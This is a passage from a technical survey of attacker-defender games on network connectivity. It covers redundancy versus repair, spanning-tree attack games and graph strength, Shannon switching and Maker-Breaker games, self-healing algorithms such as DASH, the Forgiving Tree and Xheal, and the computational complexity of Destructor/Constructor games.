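edges. If k is 0, recovery is so quick that no attack pays, and the defender builds a tree, relying on the prospect of quick repair to protect it.

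If k is 1 or more, the defender usually has two options. One is to build enough redundancy to survive the loss of any k edges. Every node then needs at least k + 1 edges, and since each edge serves two nodes, the network needs at least n(k + 1)/2 edges, rounded up. A design called a Harary network achieves this minimum. It starts as a ring and then links each node to its second-nearest neighbours, and so on. The other option is to build a tree, let the attacker remove one edge, and replace it. This costs n edges altogether, plus the lost time τ_R. Redundancy is cheaper if

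c_D⌈n(k − 1)/2⌉ < τ_R,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If k is 1, the left side is 0 and redundancy always wins, because a ring uses n edges, the same number as a tree and one replacement.

The one exception is when the attack comes so early that τ is less than c_D. A defender who would otherwise rely on repair then prefers to build nothing until after the attack.

In Chen and colleagues' case study, ten drones form a communication network after a disaster. The costs are c_D = 1/20 and c_A = 1/8, and the attack comes at τ = 0.3. Their formulas give the following results.

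| Recovery delay τ_R | Network built at the start | What follows | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Tree, 9 edges | No attack | 0.55 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Ring, 10 edges | No attack | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 15 edges, three per drone | No attack | 0.25 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Tree, 9 edges | Attacker removes one edge, defender replaces it | 0.5 − τ_R |
| Above 0.5 | None | Nothing | 0 |

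(Chen and colleagues describe the network at τ_R = 0.2 as a tree, but an attacker would gain 0.075 by cutting one edge of a tree, and their own result calls for the ring.)

As recovery gets slower, the defender first builds more redundancy, then returns to a tree when redundancy costs too much, this time accepting the attack. Redundancy and recovery are therefore substitutes only up to a point. The study also covers a defender who can speed up recovery at a cost of (1 − τ_R)⁴. The best choice is then a ring with a delay of about 0.25, which gives a payoff of 0.183.

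Some edges may be secure, meaning the attacker cannot remove them. Chen and colleagues treat the nodes joined by secure edges as a single node. Four nodes normally need six edges to stay connected after losing any two, but if two edges from the first node are secure, five are enough. The three nodes joined by the secure edges then count as one, and the fourth needs three edges to reach them.

### How recovery changes the timing of an attack

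If the defender is going to repair a broken tree, the attacker gains τ_R − c_A whenever the attack comes, and timing doesn't matter. It matters when the attacker can make repair not worth the cost. With 1 − τ − τ_R of the time left, the defender will add at most

h = ⌊(1 − τ − τ_R)/c_D⌋

edges. An attacker who removes h + 1 edges from a tree will see no repair, and the network stays disconnected until the end. This earns 1 − τ − (h + 1)c_A, so the attacker wants to strike early, but not so early that the defender still has time to benefit from a repair.

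In a second case study, with c_D = 1/30 and c_A = 1/20, the best time to attack is 0.515. If the attacker strikes earlier, the defender repairs the damage and the attacker earns 0.32. If the attacker strikes at 0.515, the defender gives up after losing one edge and the attacker earns 0.435. The attacker earns less the longer it waits after 0.515.

If the defender builds nothing until the danger has passed, the attacker benefits without attacking. The attacker's best plan is then to delay the threatened attack for as long as the defender will keep waiting.

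This analysis of timing is limited by its assumption that the defender knows τ before building anything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender might know only how likely each time is, and suggest planning with the average. A defender who expects an attack at 0.5 but suffers one at 0.2 would have to work out a new repair plan, and might have built a different network had they known. The model also includes only one attack, so a repair never has to withstand another.

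### Scoring a topology by the value of a game

An equilibrium can also provide a score for a graph, one that depends only on the graph and the rules of the game.

In *How to Choose Communication Links in an Adversarial Environment?*, Gueye, Walrand and Anantharam study a game in which a network operator picks a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects every node without forming a loop. Many real networks send their traffic over such a tree so that messages reach every node without looping. The attacker, who doesn't see the operator's choice, picks one edge, and the attack succeeds if that edge is in the tree. Both sides may choose at random.

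This game has no repair. The attacker strikes once and the operator cannot switch to another tree afterwards, so the game measures robustness rather than resilience.

With free attacks, we can find the attacker's chance of success on three graphs by symmetry:

- **A tree** has only one spanning tree, which uses every edge. Any attack succeeds, so the chance is 1.
- **A ring of four nodes** has four spanning trees, each leaving out one edge. An attacker who picks an edge at random hits the operator's tree with probability 3/4, whichever tree it is. An operator who leaves out a random edge uses each edge with probability 3/4, so no attack can do better.
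- **Four fully linked nodes** have six edges, and each spanning tree uses three. An attacker who picks at random succeeds half the time. The operator can hold the attacker to this by tossing a coin between two spanning trees with no edge in common, such as the paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3.

In less regular graphs, some edges are better targets than others. For a set of edges F, let M(F) be the smallest number of edges in F that a spanning tree can contain. An attacker who picks one edge at random from F succeeds with probability at least M(F)/|F|, where |F| is the number of edges in F. A critical set maximizes this ratio, and Gueye and colleagues prove that the maximum equals the attacker's chance of success in equilibrium.

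M(F) has a simple meaning. If removing F splits a connected graph into c components, every spanning tree needs at least c − 1 edges of F to join them, and some tree needs no more. The inverse of the ratio is therefore

|F| / (c − 1),

the number of edges removed per additional component. The smallest value of this over all sets that disconnect the graph is known as the graph's strength. With free attacks, the attacker's chance of success is 1 divided by the strength. The strengths of the three graphs are 1, 4/3 and 2.

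A critical set need not be a smallest cut. Removing two edges disconnects the ring, but an attacker who picks one of those two at random succeeds only half the time, because the operator can leave one of them out. Picking at random from all four edges raises the chance to 3/4.

Strength can also reflect improvements that leave λ unchanged. The seven-node graph from the start has two triangles joined only through X, and either of X's edges is a critical set by itself, so the attack always succeeds. Linking B to E lowers the attacker's chance of success to 2/3 and raises λ from 1 to 2. Linking A to D as well lowers the chance to 3/5, but λ stays at 2 because C, F and X still have only two edges each.

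### When attacks cost something

If attacking edge e costs μ(e), Gueye and colleagues subtract the average cost from the ratio:

θ(F) = (M(F) − μ(F)) / |F|,

where μ(F) is the total cost of attacking the edges in F one by one. The critical sets are now those with the highest θ. If the highest θ is positive, it is the attacker's expected net gain. If it is negative, the attacker stays away.

One example is a graph of two triangles joined by a single edge. If attacks are free, the joining edge is critical and the attacker always succeeds. But if attacking it costs 2 and attacking any other edge costs 0.5, the joining edge has a θ of −1 and each triangle has a θ of 1/6. The attacker then picks a random edge from one of the triangles. These costs move the attack away from the obvious weak point and make it much less profitable.

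The operator may have to keep choosing its tree at random even when the attacker never attacks. In another example, every edge costs at least 0.6 to attack, and the attacker stays away as long as the operator varies the tree. If the operator always used the same tree, the attacker would be certain to hit it and would gain 0.4 by attacking an edge that cost 0.6.

The score treats every successful hit as a total loss, whether it cuts off one node or half the network. Gueye and Marbukh (2012), in *Towards a Metric for Communication Network Vulnerability to Attacks*, instead measure how much value a network loses when it splits into two parts. If a network's value grows with the square of the number of nodes, splitting eight nodes into 4 and 4 loses half the value, while splitting them into 7 and 1 loses 22 percent. They propose the expected loss in equilibrium as a measure of vulnerability.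 The critical edges then depend on how a network's value grows with its size, and there is no agreement on that.

### One round or many

A single round is much easier to solve than a long game, and sometimes solving one round is enough. If every round starts from the same graph with the same budgets, nothing that happens in one round affects the next, so repeating the single-round equilibrium is an equilibrium of the long game. In a zero-sum game, the expected loss per round is also the same as in the single-round game.

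The jamming game is close to this, except that the remaining energy carries over. Nugraha and colleagues solve each round of the original game separately, without considering how energy spent now will limit the players later. Their result is an equilibrium of each round but not necessarily of the whole sequence. The difference can matter. In the three-agent case, an attacker who looks two parts ahead may hold back strong jamming even though it would do more damage now.

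In games where repairs last, a single-round analysis can fail to identify the best repair. On the six-node ring, it gives all ten of the defender's possible repairs the same value because each leaves the graph connected. Looking one attack further ahead is enough to single out the repair that restores the ring, which solves the whole game.

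## When disconnection is certain and when it can be prevented

Some versions of the game are simple enough to prove who wins, without simulated players or assumed payoffs.

### The condition for surviving an attack

Suppose the attacker knows the whole graph and can remove up to k_a nodes in a turn. The smallest cut contains κ nodes, so the attacker can disconnect the graph in this turn exactly when

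κ ≤ k_a.

The exception is a complete graph, which stays connected no matter how many nodes the attacker removes. If the attacker removes edges instead of nodes, the condition becomes λ ≤ k_a.

In a game that ends at the first disconnection, the defender needs κ above k_a before every attack. Removing one node lowers κ by at most 1, so a graph with κ = k_a + 1 survives the attack. But the attack may leave κ as low as 1, and the defender then has only one turn to raise it back to k_a + 1.

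This takes a lot of edges. As in the three-stage game, every node needs at least k_a + 1 of them, so the graph needs at least

n(k_a + 1)/2

edges. For 1,000 nodes and 100 removals per turn, the budget in Cartledge and Nelson's simulations, the minimum is 50,500 edges, about a tenth of all possible edges. Harary networks achieve this minimum here too.

Repairs also require many new edges. Suppose every node has 101 edges and the attacker removes 100 nodes, no two of which share an edge. The graph loses 10,100 edges. To bring every survivor back to 101 edges, the defender must add at least 5,050 edges if it adds no nodes, or 10,100 if it replaces the 100 lost nodes.

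Most of the graphs in the experiments had far fewer edges than this. Cartledge and Nelson's random graph, for example, had a κ of at most 6. In Kim and Anderson's game, the last node to join in each round has exactly m edges, so an attacker with k_a ≥ m can cut it off immediately. Their attacker had ten removals per round, and for 13 of the 15 networks, the best defence was listed with an m of ten or less. A fully informed attacker could have disconnected any of those 13 in every round.

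An attacker with such a budget can disconnect a sparse graph, so when the graph stays connected, it is because the attacker follows a fixed profile. Kim and Anderson's results can still hold, because they measured the largest component. If each node has three edges, an attacker with ten removals can be sure of isolating only about three nodes per turn, which hardly changes the size of that component.

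### Does the larger budget always win?

Cartledge and Nelson conclude that a graph will "eventually be destroyed" if the attacker can remove more than the defender can restore. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker removes, what the defender restores, and what "destroyed" means.

The claim holds for edges if the set of nodes stays the same and the budgets are fixed numbers. If the graph starts with M edges, the number left after the attack in round t is

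M − k_a − (t − 1)(k_a − k_d).

Once the number of edges falls below n − 1, the minimum for a connected graph, the graph is disconnected no matter which edges the attacker removed. With 1,000 nodes, 3,000 edges, k_a = 100 and k_d = 90, this happens by the 192nd attack.

If the attacker removes more nodes per round than the defender adds, the graph will eventually disappear, but it may never become disconnected before then. Suppose all 1,000 nodes are linked to one another, the attacker removes 100 per round, and the defender adds 50 and links each to every other node. The graph stays connected until the 19th attack removes the last 100 nodes.

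The claim can fail if one budget is a percentage, which Cartledge and Nelson's rules allow. Suppose a graph starts with 1,000 nodes, and in each round the attacker removes 10 percent of the nodes present and the defender then adds 50. In the first round, the attacker removes 100 nodes, twice as many as the defender adds. But the attacks get smaller as the graph shrinks, and its size after repair settles at 500, where 10 percent is exactly 50. With equal percentages, the graph keeps shrinking. If the attacker removes 10 percent and the defender then adds 10 percent of what is left, the graph loses 1 percent of its nodes per round, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

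The defender can lose even when both sides have equal budgets. On the six-node ring, each side had a budget of one node, yet nine of the defender's ten possible repairs led to defeat on the next turn. More generally, a defender who replaces every lost node still loses if the new nodes have k_a edges or fewer. Even an unlimited repair budget does not help if κ starts at k_a or below, because the game ends before the defender's first turn.

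If κ starts above k_a, a defender with the same node budget as the attacker can prevent disconnection, provided the defender knows exactly what was lost and has enough edges to restore it all.

### Protecting edges instead of replacing them

In another version, called the Shannon switching game, the defender cannot add anything but can make existing edges permanent. Each turn, the attacker deletes one unprotected edge and the defender protects one. In the original game, which Claude Shannon invented around 1950, the defender tries to connect two particular nodes, but in the version relevant here, the protected edges must connect all the nodes.

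Alfred Lehman solved the game in 1964. If the attacker moves first, the defender can win exactly when the graph contains two spanning trees with no edge in common. Each spanning tree has n − 1 edges, so the graph needs at least 2n − 2. Hefetz, Krivelevich and colleagues (2009) note this minimum in *Global Maker-Breaker games on sparse graphs*. It also follows because the defender gets at most half the edges and needs n − 1 of them to connect the nodes.

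Four fully linked nodes have six edges, exactly the minimum. They form two separate spanning trees, the paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3. A game might go as follows:

1. The attacker deletes 2–3, which splits the first path into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The defender protects 1–3, an edge of the second path that rejoins the two parts.
2. The attacker deletes 2–4. The defender protects 1–2, so nodes 1, 2 and 3 are now permanently connected.
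3. Two edges still lead to node 4, from nodes 1 and 3. The attacker deletes one and the defender protects the other.

The same reply works on any graph that meets Lehman's condition. When the attacker deletes an edge from one tree, that tree falls into two parts. The other tree still connects all the nodes, so it has an edge between those parts. The defender protects that edge and treats its two ends as a single node. The resulting graph has one fewer node and again has two separate spanning trees, so the defender can repeat the reply. If the attacker deletes an edge in neither tree, the defender can protect any edge between two of the remaining nodes. After n − 1 replies, only one node is left, so the protected edges connect the whole graph.

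The condition is also necessary. William Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams independently proved in 1961 that a graph has two separate spanning trees exactly when every division of its nodes into k groups leaves at least 2(k − 1) edges between the groups. If some division leaves at most 2k − 3, the attacker can win by deleting only edges between those groups. Since the attacker moves first, the defender can protect at most k − 2 of these edges, but joining k groups takes k − 1. Lehman's condition is equivalent to the graph strength from the spanning-tree game being at least 2.

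A ring of four nodes has a strength of only 4/3. After the attacker deletes one edge, the defender needs all three remaining edges but can protect only one before the next deletion. *Positional games on random graphs* gives the condition for the defender to win when moving first: the graph must contain a spanning tree and a separate set of edges, without loops, that connects the nodes into two groups. This takes at least 2n − 3 edges, which is five for four nodes, so the defender would lose on the four-edge ring even when moving first.

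| Graph on four nodes | Edges | If the attacker moves first | If the defender moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 6 | Defender wins | Defender wins |
| One link missing | 5 | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
| Ring | 4 | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |

If the defender could replace a deleted edge, the ring would stay connected forever against one deletion per turn, because its λ is 2. In the switching game the damage accumulates, so the defender needs more redundancy at the start. *Component Games on Regular Graphs* (2013) notes that a graph is always safe if every node has four edges and λ is 4. With λ at 2 or 3, the result depends on the graph. For example, the graph formed by a cube's corners and edges has λ = 3, but it has only 12 edges and would need 14 to be safe.

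In large random graphs, the only real obstacle to the defender is nodes with too few edges. If we add edges at random to a set of nodes, the defender almost surely gains a winning position as soon as every node has at least two edges. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, this typically happens when the average degree reaches about 9.

### When the attacker deletes more than one edge

Lehman's theorem assumes that the attacker deletes one edge per turn. If the attacker deletes two and the defender still protects one, 2n − 2 edges are far too few. Hefetz and colleagues show that for large n, the defender then needs a graph with at least about ½n ln n edges, and that a well-designed graph with about n log₂ n edges is enough. For 1,000 nodes, these formulas give roughly 3,500 and 10,000 edges, compared with 1,998 when the attacker deletes one edge per turn. If the graph has fewer edges than the lower bound,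 the attacker can isolate a node, because it can remove edges from many nodes at once while each protected edge saves at most two.

*Doubly biased Maker-Breaker Connectivity game* (2011) uses a similar attack on graphs where every pair of nodes is linked. Suppose there are ten nodes, the attacker deletes eight edges per turn, and the defender protects four. Each node has nine edges, so the attacker cannot isolate one in a single turn. On the first turn, the attacker's eight deletions include five edges that together touch all ten nodes, leaving each node with at most eight edges. The defender's four protected edges touch at most eight nodes, so at least two nodes have no protected edges. On the next turn, the attacker deletes all the remaining edges of one of them. The graph started with λ = 9, above the attacker's budget of 8, but the defender could not replace the edges lost in the first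 turn.

In *Multistage Positional Games* (2022), protection lasts for only one stage. When every edge has been deleted or protected, the protected edges become the graph for the next stage, and the attacker can delete them. A graph of 16 nodes with an edge between every pair has 120 edges, which can be split into eight spanning trees that share no edges. The defender can pair up the trees and save one from each pair, leaving four trees after the first stage, two after the second and one after the third. Removing any of the last tree's 15 edges disconnects the graph, so the attacker wins the fourth stage with one deletion. In general, the defender can keep a graph that starts with all possible edges between n nodes connected for only about log₂ n − 1 stages.

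### Repair by the neighbours

The κ condition does not seem to apply to self-healing algorithms, which repair a network after each deletion of a single node. DASH, the repair rule introduced earlier, can keep even a star connected, although a star has κ = 1.

These algorithms define success differently. In Trehan's notation, the κ condition applies to the damaged graph Hₜ, while a self-healing algorithm guarantees only that the repaired graph Gₜ is connected. Under Cartledge and Nelson's rules, the star would lose before its neighbours could act.

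The attacker in this model knows the graph and the algorithm. When it deletes a node, only that node's neighbours learn of it. They exchange messages and add edges, and the attacker waits until they have finished.

The defender can easily keep the graph connected by linking the deleted node's neighbours to one another, since every path through that node entered from one neighbour and left through another. Doing this repeatedly without overloading some nodes or making paths very long is harder. The table shows four ways to repair a star with eight outer nodes after it loses its hub.

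| Repair | New edges | Highest degree | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour replaces the hub | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Neighbours form a line | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Neighbours form a binary tree | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Every pair of neighbours links | 28 | 7 | 1 |

A binary tree keeps both degree and longest distance moderate because each node has at most two others below it. But *The Forgiving Tree* (Hayes, Rustagi and colleagues, 2008) points out that under repeated attacks, simple line and binary-tree repairs can both let the longest distance grow in proportion to n. If one neighbour always takes over, its degree can also grow in proportion to n.

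To control degree, DASH puts the neighbours that have gained the fewest edges so far at the top of the binary tree and those that have gained the most at the bottom (Saia and Trehan, 2008, *Picking up the Pieces*). A node at the bottom gains one edge in place of the one it lost, so its degree does not change. If earlier repairs already connect some of the neighbours, DASH avoids linking them again.

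The proof that no node gains more than 2 log₂ n edges assigns weights to nodes. Each node starts with a weight of 1, and a deleted node's weight passes to a surviving neighbour. The edges that DASH has added never form a loop, so they make up one or more trees. For each node, Saia and Trehan track the total weight of its tree minus the weight of the heaviest branch attached to the node. They show that this figure never falls and is at least 2^(δ/2) for a node that has gained δ edges, because a node gains edges only by taking on branches whose own top nodes have gained at least as many, and such branches are heavy. The total weight is n, so δ cannot exceed 2 log₂ n. For 1,000 nodes, the limit is 19 edges.

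They also prove that an attacker can force an algorithm to add log n edges to some node whenever the algorithm links only the deleted node's neighbours and adds at most a constant number of edges to a node per attack. DASH is therefore close to the best possible for rules of this kind, though it guarantees nothing about distances.

### The Forgiving Tree

Hayes and colleagues designed the Forgiving Tree to limit both degree and distance. Before the first attack, the nodes build a rooted spanning tree. Each node then prepares a "will" that specifies how its children (the nodes directly below it) should reconnect if the node disappears. Each child stores only its own part of the will.

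When the attacker deletes a node, a small binary tree of virtual nodes replaces it, with the deleted node's children as the leaves. Each virtual node is simulated by one of these children, which makes the links that the virtual node would have. One child, the heir, simulates the virtual node that connects this tree to the deleted node's parent.

For example, suppose the attacker deletes node V, which has a parent P and four children, A, B, C and D, with D as the heir. The virtual tree has three nodes in two levels above the children. A simulates the node above A and B, C simulates the node above C and D, and B simulates the node that joins these two. D simulates a fourth node, which connects B's virtual node to P. When we merge each virtual node with the child that simulates it, five edges remain: A–B, B–C, C–D, B–D and D–P. B and D each have two more edges than before the attack, C has one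 more, and A and P have the same number. The distance from P to A has grown from 2 to 3.

If the attacker then deletes B, and B has no children, A's virtual node has only one node left below it and is no longer needed. A gives it up and takes over B's virtual node, linking to C and D. Because redundant virtual nodes are removed this way, no real node ever has more than one. A virtual node has at most three edges, so no real node ever has more than three edges above its original number.

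Distances stay limited because a balanced binary tree over d children has a height of about log₂ d. Two neighbours of the deleted node were two steps apart and end up at most about 2 log₂ d steps apart. Later deletions do not make this detour longer. If the longest distance in the original network was D and the highest degree was Δ, the longest distance afterwards is at most a constant times D log Δ.

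Some lengthening of paths is unavoidable. Suppose an attacker deletes the hub of a star with 1,024 outer nodes, each with one edge. If no outer node may end up with more than three edges above its original count, each can have at most four. A node can then reach at most four others in one step, 12 more in the second and 36 more in the third. Within five steps it can reach at most 485 nodes, counting itself, so some pair must be at least six steps apart. Before the attack, all outer nodes were two steps from each other.

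### The Forgiving Graph and Xheal

The Forgiving Tree needs a set-up phase and cannot handle new nodes. It also limits only the longest distance in the network, so two nodes that were close could end up far apart. *The Forgiving Graph* (Hayes, Saia and Trehan, 2009) removed these limitations. Its attacker can also insert nodes and choose their links. The algorithm's guarantees compare the repaired graph with G′, the graph with all the insertions but none of the deletions. The distance between any two remaining nodes is at most log₂ n times their distance in G′, where n is the number of nodes seen so far, including deleted ones.

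This algorithm again replaces a deleted node with a tree of virtual nodes. If the deleted node was already part of such trees, the algorithm merges them in a way that resembles adding binary numbers. For example, a tree with five nodes at the bottom consists of complete trees of sizes 4 and 1, and a tree with three consists of complete trees of sizes 2 and 1. To merge them, the algorithm joins the two trees of size 1 into a tree of size 2, joins that with the other tree of size 2, and joins the result with the tree of size 4 to produce one complete tree of size 8. The merged tree always has the smallest possible height, so distances stay short after many deletions.

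Hayes and colleagues state that no node's degree exceeds three times its degree in G′. For each lost neighbour, a survivor simulates a virtual node in the new tree. Their proof counts the virtual node's three edges but omits the survivor's own edge as a leaf of the tree, so the correct factor seems to be 4. If a star with 16 outer nodes loses its hub, two of the outer nodes simulate virtual nodes just below the top of the new tree, and each goes from one edge to four. The main result still holds, since degrees grow by at most a constant factor.

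Trees have another weakness, which Pandurangan and Trehan (2011), in *Xheal*, set out to fix. They measure it by edge expansion, which is the smallest value of

(edges leaving a set of nodes) / (nodes in the set)

over all sets containing at most half the nodes. A star has an expansion of 1. If a star with 1,000 outer nodes loses its hub and the survivors form a binary tree, the expansion drops to about 1/500, because a single edge near the top connects almost half the nodes to the rest.

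Xheal therefore links the deleted node's neighbours into an expander, a graph with few edges per node but high expansion. Pandurangan and Trehan call this group a cloud. If the attacker later deletes a node that belongs to several clouds, the algorithm repairs each cloud, then connects them by linking one free node from each into another expander. If it runs out of free nodes, it merges the clouds, which takes more work but happens rarely.

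If each node has g edges within a cloud, a node with degree d in G′ has at most gd + 2g edges after repair. Distances grow by at most a factor of order log n. The expansion never falls below a fixed constant or the expansion of G′, whichever is smaller.

| Algorithm | Limit on degree | Limit on distance | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Original + 2 log₂ n | None | Each node knows its neighbours' neighbours |
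| Forgiving Tree | Original + 3 | Longest distance grows by a factor of order log Δ | Spanning tree and wills |
| Forgiving Graph | 3 times the degree in G′, or 4 by the count above | Each distance grows by a factor of at most log₂ n | Each node knows its neighbours' neighbours |
| Xheal | About g times the degree in G′ | Each distance grows by a factor of order log n | Each node knows its neighbours' neighbours |

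Xheal's expanders depend on random choices that the attacker cannot see, and there is a small chance that one of them is a poor expander. *DEX* (Pandurangan, Robinson and Trehan, 2012) removed both limitations, but its algorithm maintains a specially designed network instead of repairing an arbitrary one. It starts from a virtual ring with a prime number of positions and links any two positions whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by that prime. In a ring of 23, for example, position 2 links to position 12, because 2 × 12 = 24. The algorithm assigns each real node a limited number of positions and reassigns them as nodes come and go. Each repair takes on the order of log n communication steps and changes a constant number of edges.

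*Explicit Expanding Expanders* (2015) achieves similar results without random choices. Its networks have a maximum degree of d and an expansion of roughly d/6. Removing k nodes destroys at most dk edges, and a group that breaks off must have lost at least d/6 edges per member. Therefore, even when a large attack disconnects the network, it can separate at most about 6k nodes from the main part, whichever nodes the attacker removes.

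### What breaks when many nodes go at once

After the star loses its hub, no path connects the outer nodes, so they can reconnect only if they already have each other's addresses. Most of these algorithms therefore require each node to know its neighbours' neighbours. If a hub has 1,000 neighbours, each one must store the addresses of the other 999. The Forgiving Tree's wills avoid this because each child needs only a few addresses, but nodes have to update the wills after every attack.

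If each node stores the addresses of its neighbours' neighbours, the survivors can reconnect after a single deletion, but may not be able to after several at once. In the seven-node graph where X links A in triangle ABC to D in triangle DEF, A and D have each other's addresses because both are neighbours of X. If the attacker deletes only X, they can connect directly. If the attacker deletes X and A together, B and C survive but have no address for D, E or F, and the split is permanent.

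Saia and Trehan state that DASH can handle any number of simultaneous deletions as long as the neighbour-of-neighbour graph stays connected. This is the original graph with added links between every pair of nodes that are two steps apart. The κ condition then applies to this denser graph, in which the seven-node example has κ = 2 instead of 1.

Addresses can therefore replace many edges. Suppose every node has degree d. Each node then has the addresses of at most d² others, counting its neighbours and their neighbours. To be safe from 100 simultaneous deletions, it must have at least 101 addresses, so d must be at least 11. If a split that the survivors can repair doesn't count as a loss, a network of 1,000 nodes needs at least 5,500 edges instead of 50,500. This minimum doesn't guarantee safety, because the attacker might still separate a larger group of nodes.

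The speed of repair also matters, because the proofs assume that the attacker waits for each repair to finish. In several of the algorithms, repair takes longer as the network grows. An attacker who strikes during a repair is in effect deleting several nodes at once.

Other designs prepare for larger losses by giving the same job to several nodes. *Highly Dynamic and Fully Distributed Data Structures* (2024) arranges nodes in a skip list, an ordered chain with sparser chains above it as shortcuts. When nodes disappear, committees of other nodes temporarily take over their work. The surviving nodes on either side of a gap then connect to each other in O(log n) steps with high probability, even if many consecutive nodes are missing.

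*Robust Routing Made Easy* (2023) describes a related design by Kuhn and colleagues, in which nodes form groups of similar size and each group acts as a single "supernode". The network can replace lost members as long as part of each group survives. Each group needs at least k_a + 1 members to guarantee this against a fully informed attacker who deletes k_a nodes per turn. With 100 deletions per turn, a network of 1,000 nodes could have at most nine groups.

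## How hard it is to compute who wins

Lehman's theorem and the self-healing guarantees each cover one version of the game, and each needed its own proof. A single algorithm that could report which side wins for any network and any repair rules would be more convenient. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Analysis of Dynamic Networks*, Radmacher and Thomas (2008) introduced a game for studying whether such an algorithm can exist. Grüner, Radmacher and Thomas extended the results three years later in *Connectivity Games over Dynamic Networks*. No algorithm can always find the winner under the most general repair rules. One does exist for more limited rules, though it may take impractically long to run.

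### Destructor and Constructor

The attacker, Destructor, and the defender, Constructor, take turns, and both see the whole network. Some nodes are strong and the rest are ordinary. Destructor can delete one ordinary node per turn but can't delete strong nodes, which represent a network operator's maintenance resources. A deleted node becomes inactive but keeps its edges and label, so Constructor may be able to restore it later.

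Constructor has three kinds of move:

- She can move a strong node's protection along an edge to an ordinary or deleted neighbour. The neighbour becomes strong, which also restores it if it was deleted, and the node she moved from becomes ordinary.
- She can use a group of strong nodes to create a new node with an edge to each of them. The new node may be ordinary or strong, depending on the rules.
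- She can change the labels of two active neighbours. Labels represent the information that users pass along the edges.

Each game has its own list of rules, which specify the labels nodes must have before Constructor can use them in a move. Either player may skip a turn.

A ring of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, shows how movement works. Nodes 1 and 4 are strong but have labels that prevent them from moving. Node 2 is strong and mobile. Destructor deletes node 3, and Constructor has to restore it by moving the strong node from 2 to 3, because otherwise the loss of node 5 or 6 would split the network. The move leaves node 2 ordinary. Destructor then deletes node 6, which leaves the path 1–2–3–4–5, and he wins with his third deletion wherever the mobile strong node goes. If it stays at 3, he deletes node 2 and cuts off node 1. If it returns to 2, he deletes node 3 and splits the path.

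Grüner and colleagues give a larger example with two fixed strong nodes, s₁ and s₂, which represent clients communicating through unreliable nodes. Two mobile strong nodes start at u₁ and w₁. Constructor can only move them, and Destructor wins by first deleting w₃:

- If Constructor moves the strong node from w₁ to restore w₃, Destructor deletes v₁ and finally u₁ or v₂.
- If she doesn't, that strong node has to stay at w₁, because she would lose if she moved it elsewhere and Destructor deleted w₁. This leaves one mobile strong node to defend u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂, which is not enough.

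The result reverses if we add a rule that lets the two mobile strong nodes jointly create an ordinary node linked to both. When Destructor deletes v₁ or v₂, Constructor creates v₃ as a new connection between u₁ and w₁. If he deletes v₃, she creates another node, and she can continue this way forever.

### Staying connected and reconnecting

Constructor's goal is either to keep a network connected forever or to reconnect a broken one. In the first version of the game, Destructor tries to reach a disconnected network, and in the second, Constructor tries to reach a connected one. An algorithm for one version can't solve the other just by swapping the players' names, because the players have different kinds of move. Destructor can only delete nodes, while Constructor can restore, create and relabel them.

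The difference between keeping a network connected and reconnecting a broken one is clearest if Destructor never moves. Constructor can then keep a connected network connected by doing nothing. To reconnect a broken network, she still has to find the right series of moves, and under some sets of rules no algorithm can always tell whether such a series exists.

### What an algorithm can decide

Because both players see everything, one of them always has a winning strategy. That player can choose each move by looking only at the current network. The difficulty is finding out which player has the strategy.

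Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how the time or memory that an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input, which here means the starting network plus Constructor's rules. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of that size. Three classes of problem matter here, each containing the one before it:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes much longer.
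- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, in which the input size, or a power of it, appears as an exponent.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however much time and memory it has.

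| What Constructor can do | Keep the network connected | Reconnect a broken network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Create and relabel nodes, but not move strong ones | In EXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Move, relabel and create strong nodes, but not create ordinary ones | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Move strong nodes and create ordinary ones, but not relabel | Open in 2011 | Undecidable |
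| Move and relabel, but not create nodes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| Move only, with no labels | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

When Constructor has to keep the network connected, deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete even in the simplest game in the table, where she can only move strong nodes and labels play no role.

Some of the hardness results build on sabotage games, proposed by the logician Johan van Benthem, in which a runner crosses a graph while an opponent deletes one edge after each step. Finding a route through an unchanging graph is easy, but Löding and Rohde (2003), in *Solving the Sabotage Game is PSPACE-hard*, proved that the opponent's deletions make the problem as hard as any in PSPACE.

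In all these results, Constructor makes about as many changes per turn as Destructor. If she can make several moves and relabellings in one turn, the games without new nodes can become EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

### How a network can run a computer program

The proof that the general game is undecidable relies on Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed instructions. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every Turing machine whether it will eventually halt. Grüner and colleagues show how to turn any Turing machine into a network that Destructor can disconnect if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always found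 the winner would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The network has one node for each tape cell in use, labelled with the cell's symbol and the head's position relative to the cell. It also has two fixed strong nodes. One has an edge to every tape node, and the other connects to the rest of the network only through ordinary "bridge" nodes, initially three of them.

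Destructor deletes a bridge on each turn, so Constructor has to keep making new ones. Every rule that creates a bridge also changes the labels of two neighbouring tape nodes exactly as the machine's next step would change the tape, so Constructor has to simulate the machine to keep making bridges. She never runs out of bridges if the machine runs forever, but if it halts, she can't make any more and Destructor deletes those that are left.

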